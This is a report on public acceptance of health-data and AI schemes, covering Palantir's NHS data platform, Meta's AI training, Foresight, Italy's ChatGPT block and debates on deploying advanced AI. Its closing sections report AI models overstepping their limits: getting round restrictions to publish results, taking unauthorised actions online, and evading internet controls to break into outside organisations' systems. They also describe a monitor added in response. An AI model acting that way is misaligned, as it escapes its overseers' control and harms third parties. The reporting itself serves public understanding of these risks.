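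Each hospital trust (the body that runs one or more hospitals) and each regional planning board has its own version of the platform and is legally the controller of the data in it, as a family doctor's practice is of its patients' records. A minister said in an answer published by Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025) that local bodies also choose which of the platform's tools to use. NHS England, the national body, runs a separate version for planning, and local organisations remove names and NHS numbers before sending data to it. Palantir is a processor, so it may handle the data only as the controllers instruct. Family doctors are mostly outside the platform. Londonwide LMCs' *Federated Data Platform and patient queries* (2026), a guide for London practices, reports some pilot sites in England but none in London in August 2026.

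NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a consortium led by Palantir, with Accenture, PwC and two smaller partners. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, and its three-year first term began in March 2024.

### The case for the platform and the case against it

NHS England and Palantir say the company won a competitive tender and the contract guards against dependence on one supplier. They also say all NHS organisations stay in control of their data, and suppliers can't use the data for their own purposes. Palantir adds that the data stay in the UK. It says trusts using its software have recorded 117,000 additional operations, and cites a 14.3 per cent cut in discharge delays for long-stay patients. A minister told parliament in April 2026 that the platform could eventually bring benefits worth up to £2.4 billion.

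Some independent witnesses support part of this case. The Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a June session in which MPs questioned three experts. Sarah Scobie, of the health think tank the Nuffield Trust, thought the platform was a good direction for the NHS because it is based locally in the trusts, whereas earlier projects had tried to solve everything with a single system. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for Greater Manchester, said the platform was clearly benefiting hospitals that had relied on spreadsheets and written records. He also praised the common data format the NHS had developed for it.

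The same witnesses doubted the size of the benefits. Scobie pointed out that nobody knows what would have happened without the platform, and an independent evaluation will not report in full until 2029. Hennessy explained that a trust can shorten its waiting list quickly by removing people who have died or already had treatment, but the remaining patients are not necessarily seen any sooner. A committee member, citing the *Financial Times*, said that about a third of trusts were doing worse than before.

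Hennessy also worried about dependence on the supplier. Greater Manchester had built its own system from separate components, so it can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Palantir's product comes as a single package, and the trusts that had the least in place before are the most likely to be stuck with it. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, wanted the NHS to check that its data model contained nothing owned by a supplier.

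For many campaigners, however, the main objection is to Palantir itself. They point to its work for the Israeli military and for American immigration enforcement. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, also cites the view of Palantir's chair, Peter Thiel, that freedom and democracy are incompatible. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, has said its technology helped find hostages in Gaza and was not used for military targeting.

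These complaints differ, and the NHS's defence addresses only some of them. Strict rules on what a processor may do are a good reply to someone who fears that Palantir will misuse patients' records. Contextual integrity depends on who receives information and on what terms, so by that test a supplier that only follows the hospital's instructions changes little. But someone who does not want the health service to pay or depend on Palantir could accept every safeguard and still object.

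NHS England had warning of this three months before the award. *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023), by Caldicott's successor as National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, set out six conditions under which the public generally supports commercial involvement in health data. One was that the company can prove to the public that it is trustworthy. Byrne noted that Palantir had already become contentious, and that people had opted out in the past to show their distrust of a scheme.

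### Few patients objected

People did opt out, as Byrne predicted, but not many. In a letter to the committee in August 2026, the health innovation minister, James Frith, reported what he called a small spike of about 20,000 opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform in 2023, and about 60,000 more over the previous four months. He wrote that he was concerned about how mistrust of Palantir affects people's willingness to share data, but he attributed the recent rise to media interest rather than anything the programme had done. Stanciuc calculates that 60,000 people is about 0.1 per cent of England's population.

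Frith compared this with 2021, when the plan to collect patient records from family doctors pushed the opt-out rate above 5 per cent. He gave the earlier rate as below 1 per cent, which must be a mistake, since the official count was already 2.77 per cent in May 2021. Even so, the 2021 plan belonged to a public body and drew opt-outs at about 90 times the monthly rate that Palantir did. If people mainly cared about who ran a scheme, we would expect Palantir to have drawn the higher rate.

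The comparison needs caution, though, because opting out had different effects in the two cases. A minister told parliament in July 2025 that the national opt-out, which covers only secondary use, does not apply to the platform, because the national version contains no confidential patient information and the local ones use it only for direct care, according to Parallel Parliament. Opting out therefore doesn't take anyone's data off the platform, so those who opted out over Palantir were either protesting or had misunderstood what the opt-out did. In 2021, an objection could keep a patient's records out of the collection.

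People found other ways to object. The campaign group 38 Degrees coordinated more than 44,000 legal objections under data protection law (Stanciuc, 2026, *44,000 object to Palantir's NHS data platform, the Guardian reports*). Medact, a health charity that campaigns against the contract, says that over 85,000 patients have complained to their hospitals. Many people probably did more than one of these things, but even if nobody did, the total, including both rounds of opt-outs, would be about 210,000, or less than 0.4 per cent of the population.

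### Some "live" hospitals do not use the platform

Patients have no simple way to refuse, so trusts' choices may be a better guide to how well the platform has been received. According to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament, 168 trusts have signed up. NHS England lists 142 as live and 137 as reporting benefits.

In reply to more than 100 freedom of information requests from Medact, 29 trusts that NHS England lists as "realising benefits" from the Palantir platform said that it was not live or that they used none of its applications. University Hospitals of North Midlands said it had no intention of rolling the platform out (Stanciuc, 2026, *29 NHS trusts said to benefit from Palantir don't use it*). NHS England says its list includes trusts that use the tools for back-office data work. For example, it counts Torbay and South Devon as live because the systems for submitting data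 are in place, although the trust says it is not using the platform operationally.

So both sides may be telling the truth about different things. If "live" means that staff use the platform to run the hospital, the 29 trusts don't count, which leaves at most 113, or two thirds of those that signed up. Germany's patient record has the same gap between enrolment and active use, though here it is institutions that aren't using the system.

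The trusts' answers do not show that they stayed away because of Palantir. Hennessy told the committee that some, including his own organisation, already had similar tools. Others may lack staff or money. Doctors' attitudes also matter. Frith said that mistrust was reducing health professionals' support for the platform, and in 2026 the British Medical Association encouraged family doctors to stop signing new voluntary agreements to share data for secondary uses.

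### The contract will end in March 2029

The first term of Palantir's contract was due to end in March 2027, and the government had until December 2026 to decide what to do after that. Two parliamentary committees recommended ending the contract when the first term finished. One of them, the health committee, argued that "serious mistrust" of Palantir could stop patients from sharing data, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*.

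On 16 November 2026 Frith told parliament that Palantir's NHS data platform contract would end in March 2029. The government extended it by two years, although the terms allowed it to run until 2031. The search for a successor will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. *UK to end Palantir's NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government wants more room for British technology but will let foreign firms bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

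A government review had reportedly concluded that nobody could replace Palantir by March 2027. Hegarty (2026) replied in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* that no replacement was needed by then, because the contract obliges the company to provide support for up to 24 months after it ends. Good Law Project celebrated the announcement in *WIN* (2026), Foxglove warned that Palantir would use the extra time to prepare for the next contract, and Palantir called it good news for patients and the NHS.

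The choice of operator therefore harmed the platform more in parliament than among patients. Over 99 per cent of people took no formal step against it, but members of parliament, campaigners and some health workers made the contract hard to defend. Frith's stated reason was that the NHS should avoid depending too much on one supplier, which would be sensible even if everybody liked Palantir. But without the mistrust, two committees would probably not have paid this much attention to a software contract.

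### Separating the operator from everything else

A survey experiment could separate the effects of issuer and data storage on support for the Swiss e-ID, which the two votes could not. Each respondent would get a description of one of four versions, chosen at random, with the e-ID issued by either the state or companies and the data stored either on the phone or centrally. About 3,100 people would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point effect of either feature, and gfs.bern already surveys that many after a vote. If the issuer accounts for most of the swing between the votes, the state version should win by a wide margin even with central storage. The survey would measure only what people say, as the British experiment on contact tracing apps did, but its answers could be compared with two real votes.

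England's change of supplier in 2029 could show whether people behave differently when another company runs the scheme, provided that Palantir does not win again. The NHS could move trusts to the new supplier in random order, keeping the same functions, controllers and rules on data. Halfway through, it could compare patients' complaints and staff use in the trusts that had moved with those in the trusts still waiting. Complaints to each hospital would be a better measure than national opt-outs, which are not tied to any trust. The new software may be better or worse than the old, which would affect how much staff use it but should matter less to patients who never see it. If complaints hardly differed, the company's name would have mattered less than campaigners think.

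In Iceland, the same company sought health data on two different sets of terms, and people responded differently. In December 1998 parliament authorised a database of the whole population's health records, and in 2000 the government gave deCODE genetics, a private company, a 12-year licence to build it and profit from it. Records would be included unless people objected. About 20,000 people did, some 7 per cent of the population, and many doctors refused to cooperate. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a woman who wanted to keep her dead father's records out because they could reveal facts about her, and found the law's privacy protection inadequate. The company never built the database. But deCODE also asked Icelanders individually to give blood and health information for its genetic studies, and over the following years more than half of all adults agreed. The two requests were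 not equal, because deCODE asked for less in each study than the database would have taken, but most of the people who agreed knew which company was asking.

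## AI systems accepted in some places and stopped in others

Patient records, contact tracing apps and smart meters pass data to someone who reads it or to a program that matches it. When a company trains an AI model, its software instead processes huge amounts of text or images and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gets better at predicting what comes next. Nobody looks up any particular person. But the company can't easily remove one person's data from a finished model, so people have to object before training starts. Some of the data can also be recovered from the model. *AI hot mess*, an essay by the German law professor Pesch, cites studies in which researchers extracted passages of training data from language models, including people's contact details.

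People may therefore object to the data an AI system learned from as well as to what it does. Two of the three cases below began with objections to the data, and Italy's dispute over ChatGPT involved both kinds of objection.

### Meta's plan to train on public posts

In June 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, emailed its European users about a new privacy policy. It planned to train its AI models on adults' public posts, photos and comments without asking for consent. European data protection law allows this if the company needs the data for a "legitimate interest" that people's own interests don't outweigh, but people must be able to object. Meta provided a form for objecting, but it was so deep in the settings that users posted step-by-step guides to finding it.

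The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries about Meta's AI plans. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. The commission asked Meta to wait, and on 14 June Meta agreed, saying it was disappointed (*Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request*, The Irish Times, 2024). Meta also paused in the UK at the British regulator's request.

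Brazil's data protection authority went further, ordering Meta on 2 July to stop training AI on personal data and threatening a fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) a day. It said Meta had told people too little, made objecting too hard and failed to protect children's data. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil. On 30 August the authority lifted the order because Meta had promised to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out the accounts of under-18s. Meta resumed its UK plan in September.

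Meta's AI training on EU users' data was delayed until 27 May 2025, partly because the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, first asked its counterparts for a common opinion. The commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta made in the meantime, including notices to all users, a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps, more time to object, and filters on the data and the models' output.

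Americans were not given the option to object. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, found it when she made her computer appear to be in London, but it disappeared when she went back to an American address. In September 2024 a Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had used Australian adults' public posts going back to 2007 and had not offered them Europe's opt-out. Six years earlier, when Australians could opt out of My Health Record, a tenth of them did.

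The operator, the type of data and the default were the same in every country, so none of them can explain why the terms differed. Public opinion is a poor explanation too, since nobody has shown that Brazilians minded much more than Australians. The countries differed in whether a regulator had the power to stop Meta and was willing to use it.

### What silence meant to Meta's users

Meta counted everyone who didn't object as included, and Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's website, warned people that silence would count as approval. Euronews reported that regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg also issued warnings in April 2025. Meta has not published how many people objected. A breakdown by country would be useful because users across the EU had the same form and deadline. A higher objection rate in Belgium and the Netherlands than in neighbouring countries would suggest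 that a regulator's warning can overcome the default.

Schrems wanted Meta to use an opt-in. According to Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI*, he argued that Meta had about 400 million users in Europe and that consent from 10 per cent of them, or 40 million people, would clearly be enough to train a language model. A 2025 poll commissioned by his own group, noyb, found that only 7 per cent of German users wanted Meta to train on their data. If the rest of Europe felt the same, that would be 28 million people, so an opt-in might fall short of his target. But more people say yes when someone asks them directly, as the Dutch and French patient records showed, and 28 million people would still provide a lot of text. A bigger problem might be that volunteers would not be typical of European users, which matters if the model is supposed to reflect them.

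Even people who objected could not be sure that their data would be kept out of AI training. Pesch points out that an objection affects only future training. Other people may also post photos of someone who has objected. The Norwegian data protection authority said in November 2026 that people could object but that it was almost impossible to be certain of the result, according to NTB's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026).

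### The German ruling and the dispute over business accounts

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it began. The court refused on 23 May 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*, the court found on a preliminary review that Meta had broken neither data protection law nor the EU's rules on large digital platforms. *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, calls the ruling a landmark for innovation and data protection.

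Pesch thinks the court got it wrong. She objects that it relied heavily on a one-page statement that the Irish regulator published the night before the hearing and that cited no provision of the law. The court also relied on informal statements from a Meta manager in California. Hamburg's regulator told the court he had serious concerns and would start an urgent procedure against Meta, but he dropped the plan after the judgment to keep the European position consistent. Pesch's account of what the judges said may be slanted, because it relies on two people who attended the hearing, one of them from the losing side. The sequence of events is public, though, and suggests that each authority was waiting for another to say no.

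A second German court dismissed a similar application in August 2025 because it saw no urgency. Neither court settled whether the training was lawful, because both cases were applications for emergency orders. The Irish regulator had asked Meta for a report on its safeguards by October 2025. The regulator's annual report for 2025 describes continued "engagement" with Meta and a new formal inquiry into X, according to a summary by the law firm Maples Group. Meta continues to train on users' public posts.

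In October 2026 Meta went further and announced terms that would let it collect content from websites connected to its business accounts. This time news publishers objected, taking the terms to mean that Meta could train AI on their journalism. Meta said the change was meant to get accurate product information for advertisements. On 28 October a Norwegian court temporarily suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, and two days later the UK's competition authority opened an investigation (Associated Press' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026)). By 5 November Meta had put the terms on hold everywhere (Cole's *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (2026)).

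The publishers had an association whose members account for about 97 per cent of Norway's newspaper circulation, and they could show a court what they stood to lose. Ordinary users, whose posts were already in use, had neither advantage.

### Foresight

Foresight is a model that predicts what will happen next to a patient. It works like autocomplete on a phone, but predicts medical events instead of words. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records of about 57 million people in England from November 2018 to December 2023. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations.

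The safeguards were close to what the government had promised after its second attempt to collect family doctors' records failed in 2021. NHS England removed direct identifiers. The researchers worked inside its secure environment, and the model stayed there. Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model. Members of the public helped approve the research. Patients could not use the national opt-out to exclude their data, because the NHS does not apply it to de-identified data.

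The researchers announced the project on 7 May 2025, and NHS England paused it within a month. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had discovered that the training data included family doctors' records collected for Covid research, and said nobody had told them. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said doctors "want to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP (2025)). The two bodies' joint committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator.

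Both sides agreed that the data had been collected for Covid research, but they disagreed about what counted as Covid research. The project's supporters described Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic. medConfidential (2025) replied in a complaint to the regulator that the approval dated from 2020, that the public register gave it a single line, and that the project had not begun until 2023. The complaint is one side's case, but it is reasonable, because a patient or doctor reading the register in 2020 could hardly have foreseen a general predictive model.

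Foresight was still paused when the researchers published a preprint in 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the team had not submitted the project for approval, and that the preprint contained no results because none had been cleared to leave the secure environment before the pause. The group asks what the enthusiastic press coverage in 2025 was based on. The regulator has released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, so outsiders can't check how the dispute stands.

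Nissenbaum's theory of privacy fits this case well. Patients expect researchers like these to see health data, and the security was good, but the terms on which doctors had handed over the records had changed. The case also supports the earlier finding that limits on purpose protect a scheme better than technical protection does, because the secure environment did not address the complaint about purpose.

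The doctors' victory may not last. The 2026 direction on research that people have consented to lets UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers, receive family doctors' data from the same pandemic collection. medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* argues that doctors had no say this time because NHS England already held the records.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT for four weeks

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it, and did nothing to keep children under 13 from using ChatGPT. A bug had also briefly exposed some users' payment details and the titles of their conversations. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

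In April the Garante told OpenAI to publish a proper privacy notice, check users' ages, and rely on consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis instead of its contract with users. OpenAI also had to let people object to the use of their data in training, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data might have been in the training text. OpenAI met enough of these demands to return on 28 April. The Garante kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined the company €15 million and told it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI said it would appeal. For the 20 months between the return and the fine, the regulator let Italians use a service that it later found had broken the law.

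Italians did not appear to want the block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. In the first two working days of the block, output in Italy fell by about half relative to the other countries, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made much more use of tools that disguise a user's location. Programmers are not typical citizens, but their response shows how strongly active users and a regulator can disagree about the same system. The nearest parallel is Norway's contact tracing app, which was also stopped, though few Norwegians tried to get it back.

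### How long the vetoes lasted

| System | Who stopped it | For how long | What had changed when it restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection authority | 4 weeks | Privacy notice, right to object, age check |
| Meta's training in Brazil | Data protection authority | 2 months | Notices, simpler form, under-18s left out |
| Meta's training in the UK | Data protection authority | 3 months | Notices, simpler form |
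| Meta's training in the EU | Irish regulator | 11 months | Notices, simpler form, filters on data |
| Foresight | NHS England, after doctors objected | Since June 2025 | Has not restarted |

Every system that a data protection authority stopped was running again within a year. The regulators secured better notices and easier ways to object, but not opt-in, so each system still included people who hadn't objected. Foresight has stayed stopped for much longer, perhaps because the doctors objected to using records for a purpose other than the one they were collected for in 2020. NHS England can't change that original purpose, whereas a company can fix a confusing form in a few weeks.

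These cases strengthen the veto-point explanation more than any other. Mass public refusal didn't stop any of these systems, and in most cases few people had any way to refuse. The veto players were not the ones Tsebelis counts, because no coalition partner or upper house was involved.

Whether a national regulator could act alone explains only part of why AI systems were stopped in some places and not others. Under European law, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had no such base in March 2023, so each national authority could act against it alone. Italy's regulator, the Garante, did so, and the others chose not to. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users, and the Irish regulator took the lead. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in January 2025 without a European base, the Garante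 blocked it within days. No national regulator has blocked Meta's training in the same way.

Those who can block a system may also do so for reasons unrelated to it. In May 2026 the British Medical Association urged family doctors to withhold patient data from outside organisations as part of a dispute over the doctors' contract (Tonkin 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). An AI project that relied on those data could have stopped that month even if every patient and doctor had liked it.

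This explanation looks stronger than it is partly because of how these cases were chosen. A regulator's order makes the news, but an AI system that people quietly stop using doesn't. Studying only systems that someone stopped, the mistake Geddes warned about, tends to make vetoes look more important than they are.

### Experiments that change one feature at a time

Horvath, James, Banducci and Beduschi (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment in the UK like the one on contact tracing apps. People compared imaginary AI systems for handling applications for parking permits and immigration visas. The systems varied in how much a human official was involved, and in features such as accuracy, cost and data sharing. More human involvement tended to raise acceptance, but it had less effect on whether people thought a system was fair.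 Adding an official may therefore win people's agreement without persuading them that the process is fairer.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, similarly found that people tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They asked 572 people to rate the input, throughput and output legitimacy of decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Scharpf and Schmidt had distinguished these three kinds of legitimacy. Politicians working alone scored highest on input legitimacy, while politicians working with AI scored as well as politicians alone on throughput and output legitimacy.

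People also care about who benefits from a decision. Lünich and Kieslich (2021), in *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?*, told 1,602 Germans, at random, that either officials or a computer system had given vaccine priority to either teachers or prisoners. Respondents thought the decision less legitimate when it favoured a group they did not prefer. Trusting the decision-maker did not soften this reaction, and the result was the same whether the decision-maker was a human or a computer. People who trusted automated systems in general were more willing to let them allocate vaccines, but they still disliked a decision that went against their preferences.

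An algorithm's results can be unacceptable however much people trust computers, as a case in Bavaria shows. In early 2021 the state used an algorithm to give out vaccination appointments, with older people first. It used the true age of people over 80, but gave younger people in the priority group, such as medical staff, a random age between 80 and 100. A 35-year-old nurse therefore had about a 95 per cent chance of ranking above someone who was 80. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and officials had to contact them by hand.

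The most direct tests of the safeguards explanation give it little support. In *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2023) ran two online survey experiments about government AI projects. They told people about six kinds of ethical safeguard: compliance with the law, ethics built into the design, limits on data gathering, a human in the loop, protection against discrimination, and technical robustness. This information had little or no effect on people's trust in the projects or support for them. Their existing attitudes, including how much they trusted the government and AI and how much they worried about privacy, did predict their answers.

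This seems to contradict Horvath and colleagues, who found that human involvement mattered. The difference may come from the method. People who compare two systems side by side can see that only one has an official checking the results. People who read about a single project, as citizens usually do with a government scheme, have nothing to compare it with. If so, the conjoint results show what people would choose if they had the choice, while the results of Kleizen and colleagues are a better guide to how people will respond to a leaflet. Neither experiment can measure the effect of ten years without a scandal.

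### Why trust in AI and use of AI diverge

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, and 66 per cent used AI regularly. At least 20 per cent of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

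In emerging economies, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. Actual use followed roughly the opposite pattern, according to Microsoft's estimates, which draw on data from its own software. In the second half of 2025, about 25 per cent of working-age people in the richer "global north" used generative AI, against 14 per cent in the "global south". India and France are extreme examples. About three quarters of Indian respondents and about a third of French ones were willing to trust AI, but Microsoft estimated use at 16 per cent in India and 44 per cent in France.

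Part of the gap arises because the sources count different people. An online survey in India reaches people with good internet access, who tend to be younger, richer and better educated than the country overall, and who may well both trust and use AI. Microsoft's figures cover the whole working-age population, including people without a computer or a reliable connection. Its method probably misses some people who use AI only on their phones or who use local services, especially in China. Correcting for these differences would narrow the gap, but the correction would have to be very large to reverse the order of France and India.

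People may not need to trust AI much to use it. Someone can ask a chatbot to tidy up an email without trusting it with anything important, and check the result in a few seconds. Employers and software companies also put AI in front of people who didn't seek it out, so defaults affect AI use too. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who thought AI systems trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 per cent by 2024, while the share of employees whose organisations used AI rose from 34 to 71 per cent. If trust drove use, the two should have risen together.

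A question about trust in "AI" may also be too vague to predict much. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, describes people as more supportive where AI helps a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it replaces judgement or threatens rights, as in surveillance. Most of the studies used surveys, and only about 12 per cent used survey experiments. Only 26, about 10 per cent, compared countries, so few can help explain why one country accepts what another rejects. Hardly any asked about AI as capable as a human across most tasks.

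The evidence therefore weakens prior trust the most as an explanation of differences between countries, though trust still predicts well what individuals say, as it did with contact tracing apps. It also weakens the version of the safeguards explanation that officials prefer, in which telling people about protections wins their support, but Foresight shows that breaching a limit on what data can be used for can still stop a project. The evidence on the operator is mixed. Changing the decision-maker from officials to a computer made little difference to how Germans judged vaccine priorities, and Meta got different terms in different countries even though the operator was the same. The effect of the default has hardly been tested, because all these systems included people who did nothing, and only Meta knows how many of its users objected.

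## Four views of what this means for deploying advanced AI

Developers are now releasing AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own and act on other computer systems. An agent can book an appointment that a chatbot would only suggest. People disagree about what experience with health data, tracing apps and smart meters implies for introducing such systems. Some want developers to release AI gradually, so that people come to accept it through use. Others want the public to authorise it first. A third group thinks who runs it matters most. A fourth criticises the comparison, saying that AI affects people in ways that a patient record or an electricity meter does not. Many people combine these views.

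### Release gradually and let use earn acceptance

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated early systems with great caution, and at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". In an earlier statement, OpenAI also argued on political grounds that a gradual transition lets people work out together what they want and gives governments time to regulate while the stakes are still fairly low.

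The best evidence for this view is that tests before release miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw it do things that the existing tests had not covered. For instance, they told it to post some results only on an internal chat service, but it got round a restriction and published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. Then it restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor.

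Data-sharing schemes also provide some support for this view. The tracing app in England and Wales gained users as it became more useful, and the right to leave a scheme seemed to reassure people in Britain and Quebec.

The problem with this view is that the developer judges its own experiment. In the case above, OpenAI decided when to pause, wrote the new tests and concluded that the results were good enough to restart. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research there, had already complained that the company's statement on safety set the burden of proof in favour of releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). People's use of an AI tool is also weak evidence that they approve of it when their employer chose the software, just as enrolment was weak evidence that Germans approved of patient records that most of them never opened.

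Defenders of gradual release can reply that the developer doesn't have to decide everything. It could publish the error rate that would make it stop, and let an outside body decide whether to widen access. They can add that waiting is also dangerous, because a society that uses no AI until somebody declares it safe will then face a very powerful system with no experience of weaker ones.

The point about experience is a good one, but the offer of an outside judge concedes that use alone is not enough.

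### Get the public's permission first

Several schemes, including Findata, the Dutch smart meters and the second Swiss e-ID, did well after somebody with authority had settled the terms. People who favour permission first would settle the terms for AI in the same way, through legislation, independent approval or public deliberation. This would give a system input legitimacy, which it cannot gain through use.

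Public deliberation on AI has already happened in French-speaking Switzerland. According to *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from the EPFL AI Center at a federal technology institute in Lausanne, organisers surveyed 734 residents and brought together 40 randomly selected citizens. The center's full report explains that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by sex and by age from 16 upwards. The 40 citizens made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes a paradox in which people used AI widely but had serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, which counting users alone would not have revealed.

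An assembly of this size can show which conditions ordinary people ask for after they have had time to learn about a subject, but it is a poor opinion poll. If 40 people chosen at random split evenly on a question, the true figure for the population could easily be 15 points higher or lower. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would have a 13 per cent chance of getting no seat (0.95 to the power of 40), unless the organisers reserved one. If the survey went to the 7,000 addresses, only about one person in ten answered, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond.

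California opened its online consultation on AI to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the most support: holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how to use AI safely. Most Californians may well want these things, but the consultation doesn't show that, because its participants chose themselves, like the people who commented on care.data's website.

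Time is the biggest difficulty. A jury of 24 people in Ireland considered AI in health care from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A developer can replace its best model in less time, while legislation takes longer than the jury did. The European Union has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The deliberations were also only advisory, so the participants' approval would not have authorised anything.

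One answer is to keep a citizens' assembly in permanent session. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommended this to the British government. Another is to approve conditions for using AI instead of approving individual products. The Irish jurors thought that AI in health care should always work alongside humans, and a rule like that still applies when a new model appears.

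The political theorist Hélène Landemore rejects the assumption that the public has to keep up with AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Among other things, the assembly would decide the pace of development. But an assembly independent of governments would lack their power to make a company stop. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), Xiyue admires assemblies but asks which questions suit them. Forty citizens are well placed to say which risks are worth running for shorter hospital queues, but not whether a company has properly sealed off its test computers.

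### Change who runs it

Some people who oppose a technology are objecting to the company that runs it. The British experiment on tracing apps and the second Swiss vote on the e-ID suggested that changing the operator can win support. On this view, a government that wants people to accept AI should offer public systems, domestic ones, or private ones under independent oversight.

The European Union has started on two of these. In October 2025 its technology commissioner, Virkkunen, announced a pilot called RAISE in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*. RAISE pools public funding, computing power, data and researchers, partly to support basic research on safe and secure frontier AI. The idea grew out of calls for a "CERN of AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries run together. The European Commission also plans a European capacity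 for evaluating models, which should start work in 2027 and strengthen outside checks on what companies build.

However, a new operator does not change how a model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute is a public body whose expert staff test AI. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A health service would be in much the same position, because it would probably run its agent on a model bought from somebody else. English hospitals already depend on Palantir, even though they control their own data.

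Supporters of public operation can argue that voters and members of parliament can question a public body and replace the people in charge, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners. This is a reasonable argument about legitimacy, even if public bodies make just as many mistakes. But it reassures only people who trust the state more than the company, as the Swiss votes showed, and it does little for safety. Domestic ownership alone offers even less, because it addresses only the worry about depending on a foreign supplier.

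### Why data schemes may be a poor guide

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says no human directed the models' actions.

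Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. An evaluation partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it was not. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

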